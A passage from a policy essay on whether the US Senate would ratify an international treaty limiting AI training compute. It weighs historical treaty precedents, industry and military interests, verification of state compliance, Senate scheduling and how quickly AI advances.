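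Other safeguards would weaken the treaty less. The armed forces could keep running existing models and building specialised systems with little computation, and better detection would help enforcement. The hardest request to meet is readiness to resume the restricted work, because a country that keeps large clusters idle but ready could abandon the limit within weeks. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore requires a member to give up or disable its clusters before it leaves. Generals who remembered the first safeguards might refuse to endorse a treaty with that clause.

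Their endorsement would not be enough anyway. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the CTBT, with safeguards, and it still lost.

### Would AI companies follow DuPont?

DuPont supported a worldwide limit on CFCs partly because it expected American limits in any case. AI companies face no comparable federal limit on training, so they lose much less without a treaty.

AI companies share DuPont's worry about competitors. Scher and colleagues write that companies whose leaders fear a catastrophe face a collective action problem, since each expects the others to carry on if it stops. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Barrett reports that in September 2026 technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act on AI. That is some evidence of interest in common rules,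 though a company gives up very little by asking the United Nations to act.

DuPont also had substitutes for CFCs that it could sell at a higher price. A training limit would leave AI companies with no obvious substitute to sell. It might still protect the leading companies, because Scher and colleagues' draft would mostly let them keep running their existing models while barring newcomers from training rivals. But their investors are counting on better models, and AI chipmakers would lose sales without this protection. I expect most of the industry would fight such a limit unless Congress was about to pass something stricter at home.

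Testing and reporting rules suit the leading companies better, because a company that already tests its models gives up little when its competitors have to do the same. But a company can favour common standards and still object to an outsider applying them. McBride and Thierer note that companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their models, which represent huge investments.

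### Would equal limits on China satisfy the Senate?

In the 1997 Byrd–Hagel resolution, the Senate demanded that developing countries accept specific commitments in the same period as industrialised ones. The AI treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would meet this demand more fully than any climate agreement has, because China would be a founding member with the same training limit as the United States. It might not meet the Senate's other main demand, that an agreement not seriously harm the American economy.

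The leading country also gives up more under equal limits. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but the gap may be smaller now. Sebastian Raschka calculated in early December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. Senators could use a short lead to argue for or against an agreement, since the United States would give up less by stopping but would also have less time to respond if China cheated.

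The Senate rejected the CTBT even though it bound all its members equally. Equal obligations remove the objection that other countries have lighter duties, but senators can still doubt that the other side will comply.

Countries outside an AI agreement would be a bigger problem than France and China were when they stayed out of the 1963 test ban. French atmospheric tests did not threaten to put France ahead of the United States. Scher and colleagues expect that an AI deal between Washington and Beijing, without enforcement elsewhere, would fail once the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

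### Could doubts about verification block a limit?

Supporters of the CTBT argued that a cheater would learn little from a test small enough to hide. Part of that argument also applies to AI. A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, while small, unmonitored clusters would need years to reach the main limit.

Two kinds of cheating are harder to rule out. One is keeping a large cluster undeclared. Scher and colleagues would look for such clusters by combining supply-chain records, power use, whistleblower reports and ordinary espionage. The other is training a new model on a declared cluster while claiming only to run existing ones.

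An AI agreement also raises the fear that inspectors would learn too much. McBride and Thierer argue that monitors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, and that nobody would grant it. The United States has raised a similar objection before, rejecting a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. That convention still has no formal inspection system, and the world learned of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme from defectors.

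Inspectors would need somewhat less access to enforce a limit on computation than McBride and Thierer suppose, because they need to know how much training the chips are doing, not how the resulting model works. But companies would certainly warn senators that inspections could leak their secrets.

The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty of 2002 despite its weak verification. Senators accepted this because neither side could gain much by hiding a few extra warheads. Supporters of a training limit cannot make the same argument. They say a single secret project could be decisive, so the more dangerous they claim superintelligence is, the better the verification they will have to show.

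### Who would control the calendar?

Opponents of the test ban treaty controlled both the Foreign Relations Committee and the Senate floor in 1999, and Democrats will control both from January 2027. James Risch, an Idaho Republican, still chairs the committee, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Committee Membership* page, but Chris Coons of Delaware is due to replace him. Jack Reed of Rhode Island is due to lead the Armed Services Committee. Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader at the start of December, and he will decide what reaches the floor, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

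Coons could give an AI treaty the months of hearings that the CTBT never had and use them to work out conditions with doubtful Republicans, but he could not make Trump negotiate a treaty or send it to the Senate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Win Control of Congress* describes the next two years as divided government. A treaty in that period would have to be acceptable to a Republican president and then to a Democratic Senate. A new president takes office in January 2029, but voters will have filled about a third of the Senate's seats again by then, so the count of 56 may be out of date.

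Schumer could schedule a vote on an AI treaty at any time, but that would help only if someone had first counted the Republican votes for it. Democrats had not done this when they demanded a vote on the test ban treaty in 1999.

### Where the comparison is weakest

None of the treaties the Senate approved restricted a technology as important to the economy as AI. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, and hardly any company depended on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. McBride and Thierer expect AI to reshape economies, and think a country that fails to develop it will become irrelevant. The nearest earlier case is Kyoto, which would have limited the use of fossil fuels, and no president sent it to the Senate. A limit on AI training would at least let people keep using the AI they already have. The loss would be in products that do not exist yet, which fewer people would defend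 than a coal mine or a car factory.

Another objection is that AI changes faster than the Senate ratifies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, if a treaty sets a fixed limit on training computation when governments sign it and the Senate acts t years later, a training run at the limit will by then produce a model that would have taken roughly 3ᵗ times as much computation at signing.

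| If the Senate took as long as it did for | Time from signature to consent | The limit would have loosened by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| The 1963 test ban | 50 days | 1.2 |
| The Montreal Protocol | 180 days | 1.7 |
| An average multilateral treaty | 3.8 years | 65 |

The last row adds the two average waits that Kelley and Pevehouse found. A delay that long would make a fixed limit ineffective, but the Senate can move much faster when a president and Senate leaders want it to. The estimate of a third a year is also uncertain, and AI that helps with research could raise the rate.

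Governments could still withdraw after ratification. Finke expects them to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than in most other fields, and so to want an easy way to withdraw. The four months' notice he proposes is fairly short, at about the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in a study he cites. A quick exit might reassure some senators, but it would also make the limit less dependable for everyone else.

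An AI agreement's limits are also harder to define. Instruments can register a nuclear explosion, and the Montreal Protocol listed eight chemicals by name. A training limit counts arithmetic operations, which are only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training makes a model particularly dangerous, so they set their limit low. Developers could try to evade the limit by splitting one large run into several, training a small model on the answers of a larger one, or letting a model compute for longer when people use it.

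The ozone treaty had the same problem, though it developed more slowly, with HFCs, the substitutes for CFCs. The Senate did not vote on limiting HFCs until 34 years after it had approved the Protocol. An AI treaty would need to close such gaps in months, so its members would have to let some body change the limit. Senators have disliked delegating that kind of power since at least the climate convention of 1992.

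### Would a binding treaty harm the United States?

McBride and Thierer think so, though they favour talks between governments and would presumably not object to an incident channel. They regard the American lead in AI as a central part of national security. They argue that a binding limit would let other countries catch up or race ahead, because states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake and authoritarian governments would never really be bound. They add that even people within one country cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and that limits on what AI can do might also limit speech that the First Amendment protects.

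McBride and Thierer are right that states break agreements, including serious ones. Besides the Soviet biological weapons programme, Wasil and colleagues describe Iran's secret nuclear work, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 and international inspectors then confirmed. Russia stopped inspections under New START in August 2022. Other governments found out in these cases, but nobody knows how many violations have stayed secret.

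The objection about definitions is strong against a treaty that requires AI to be "aligned", but weaker against one whose rules depend only on the amount of computation. The free speech objection is mainly a matter for the courts. The Supreme Court has held since the 1950s that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so a company could challenge the US law implementing the limit, and might win.

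Some of their evidence is also out of date. In January 2025 they pointed out that China had refused to sign even a non-binding document on military AI. By November 2026, according to the American treasury secretary, Xi had made Trump a vague promise about military AI, though that promise does not show that China would accept inspectors.

Scher and colleagues accept the loss of the American lead but disagree about how valuable that lead is. They think the United States would be racing towards a technology that nobody knows how to control, and that if the United States got there first, it would lose as much as China.

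This disagreement is mostly about N, the value of having no treaty, in the condition T + S > N. If the United States can expect to stay ahead safely, N is high, and a senator should probably vote no even if verification were perfect. If having no treaty means a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, N is so low that a treaty with serious gaps could still be worth approving. McBride and Thierer judged that fears of AI helping to create new weapons were exaggerated. The 17 senators who wrote to Trump in September 2026 cited recent safety incidents as proof of danger. More such incidents may do more to persuade the eleventh Republican than any improvement in the treaty's text.
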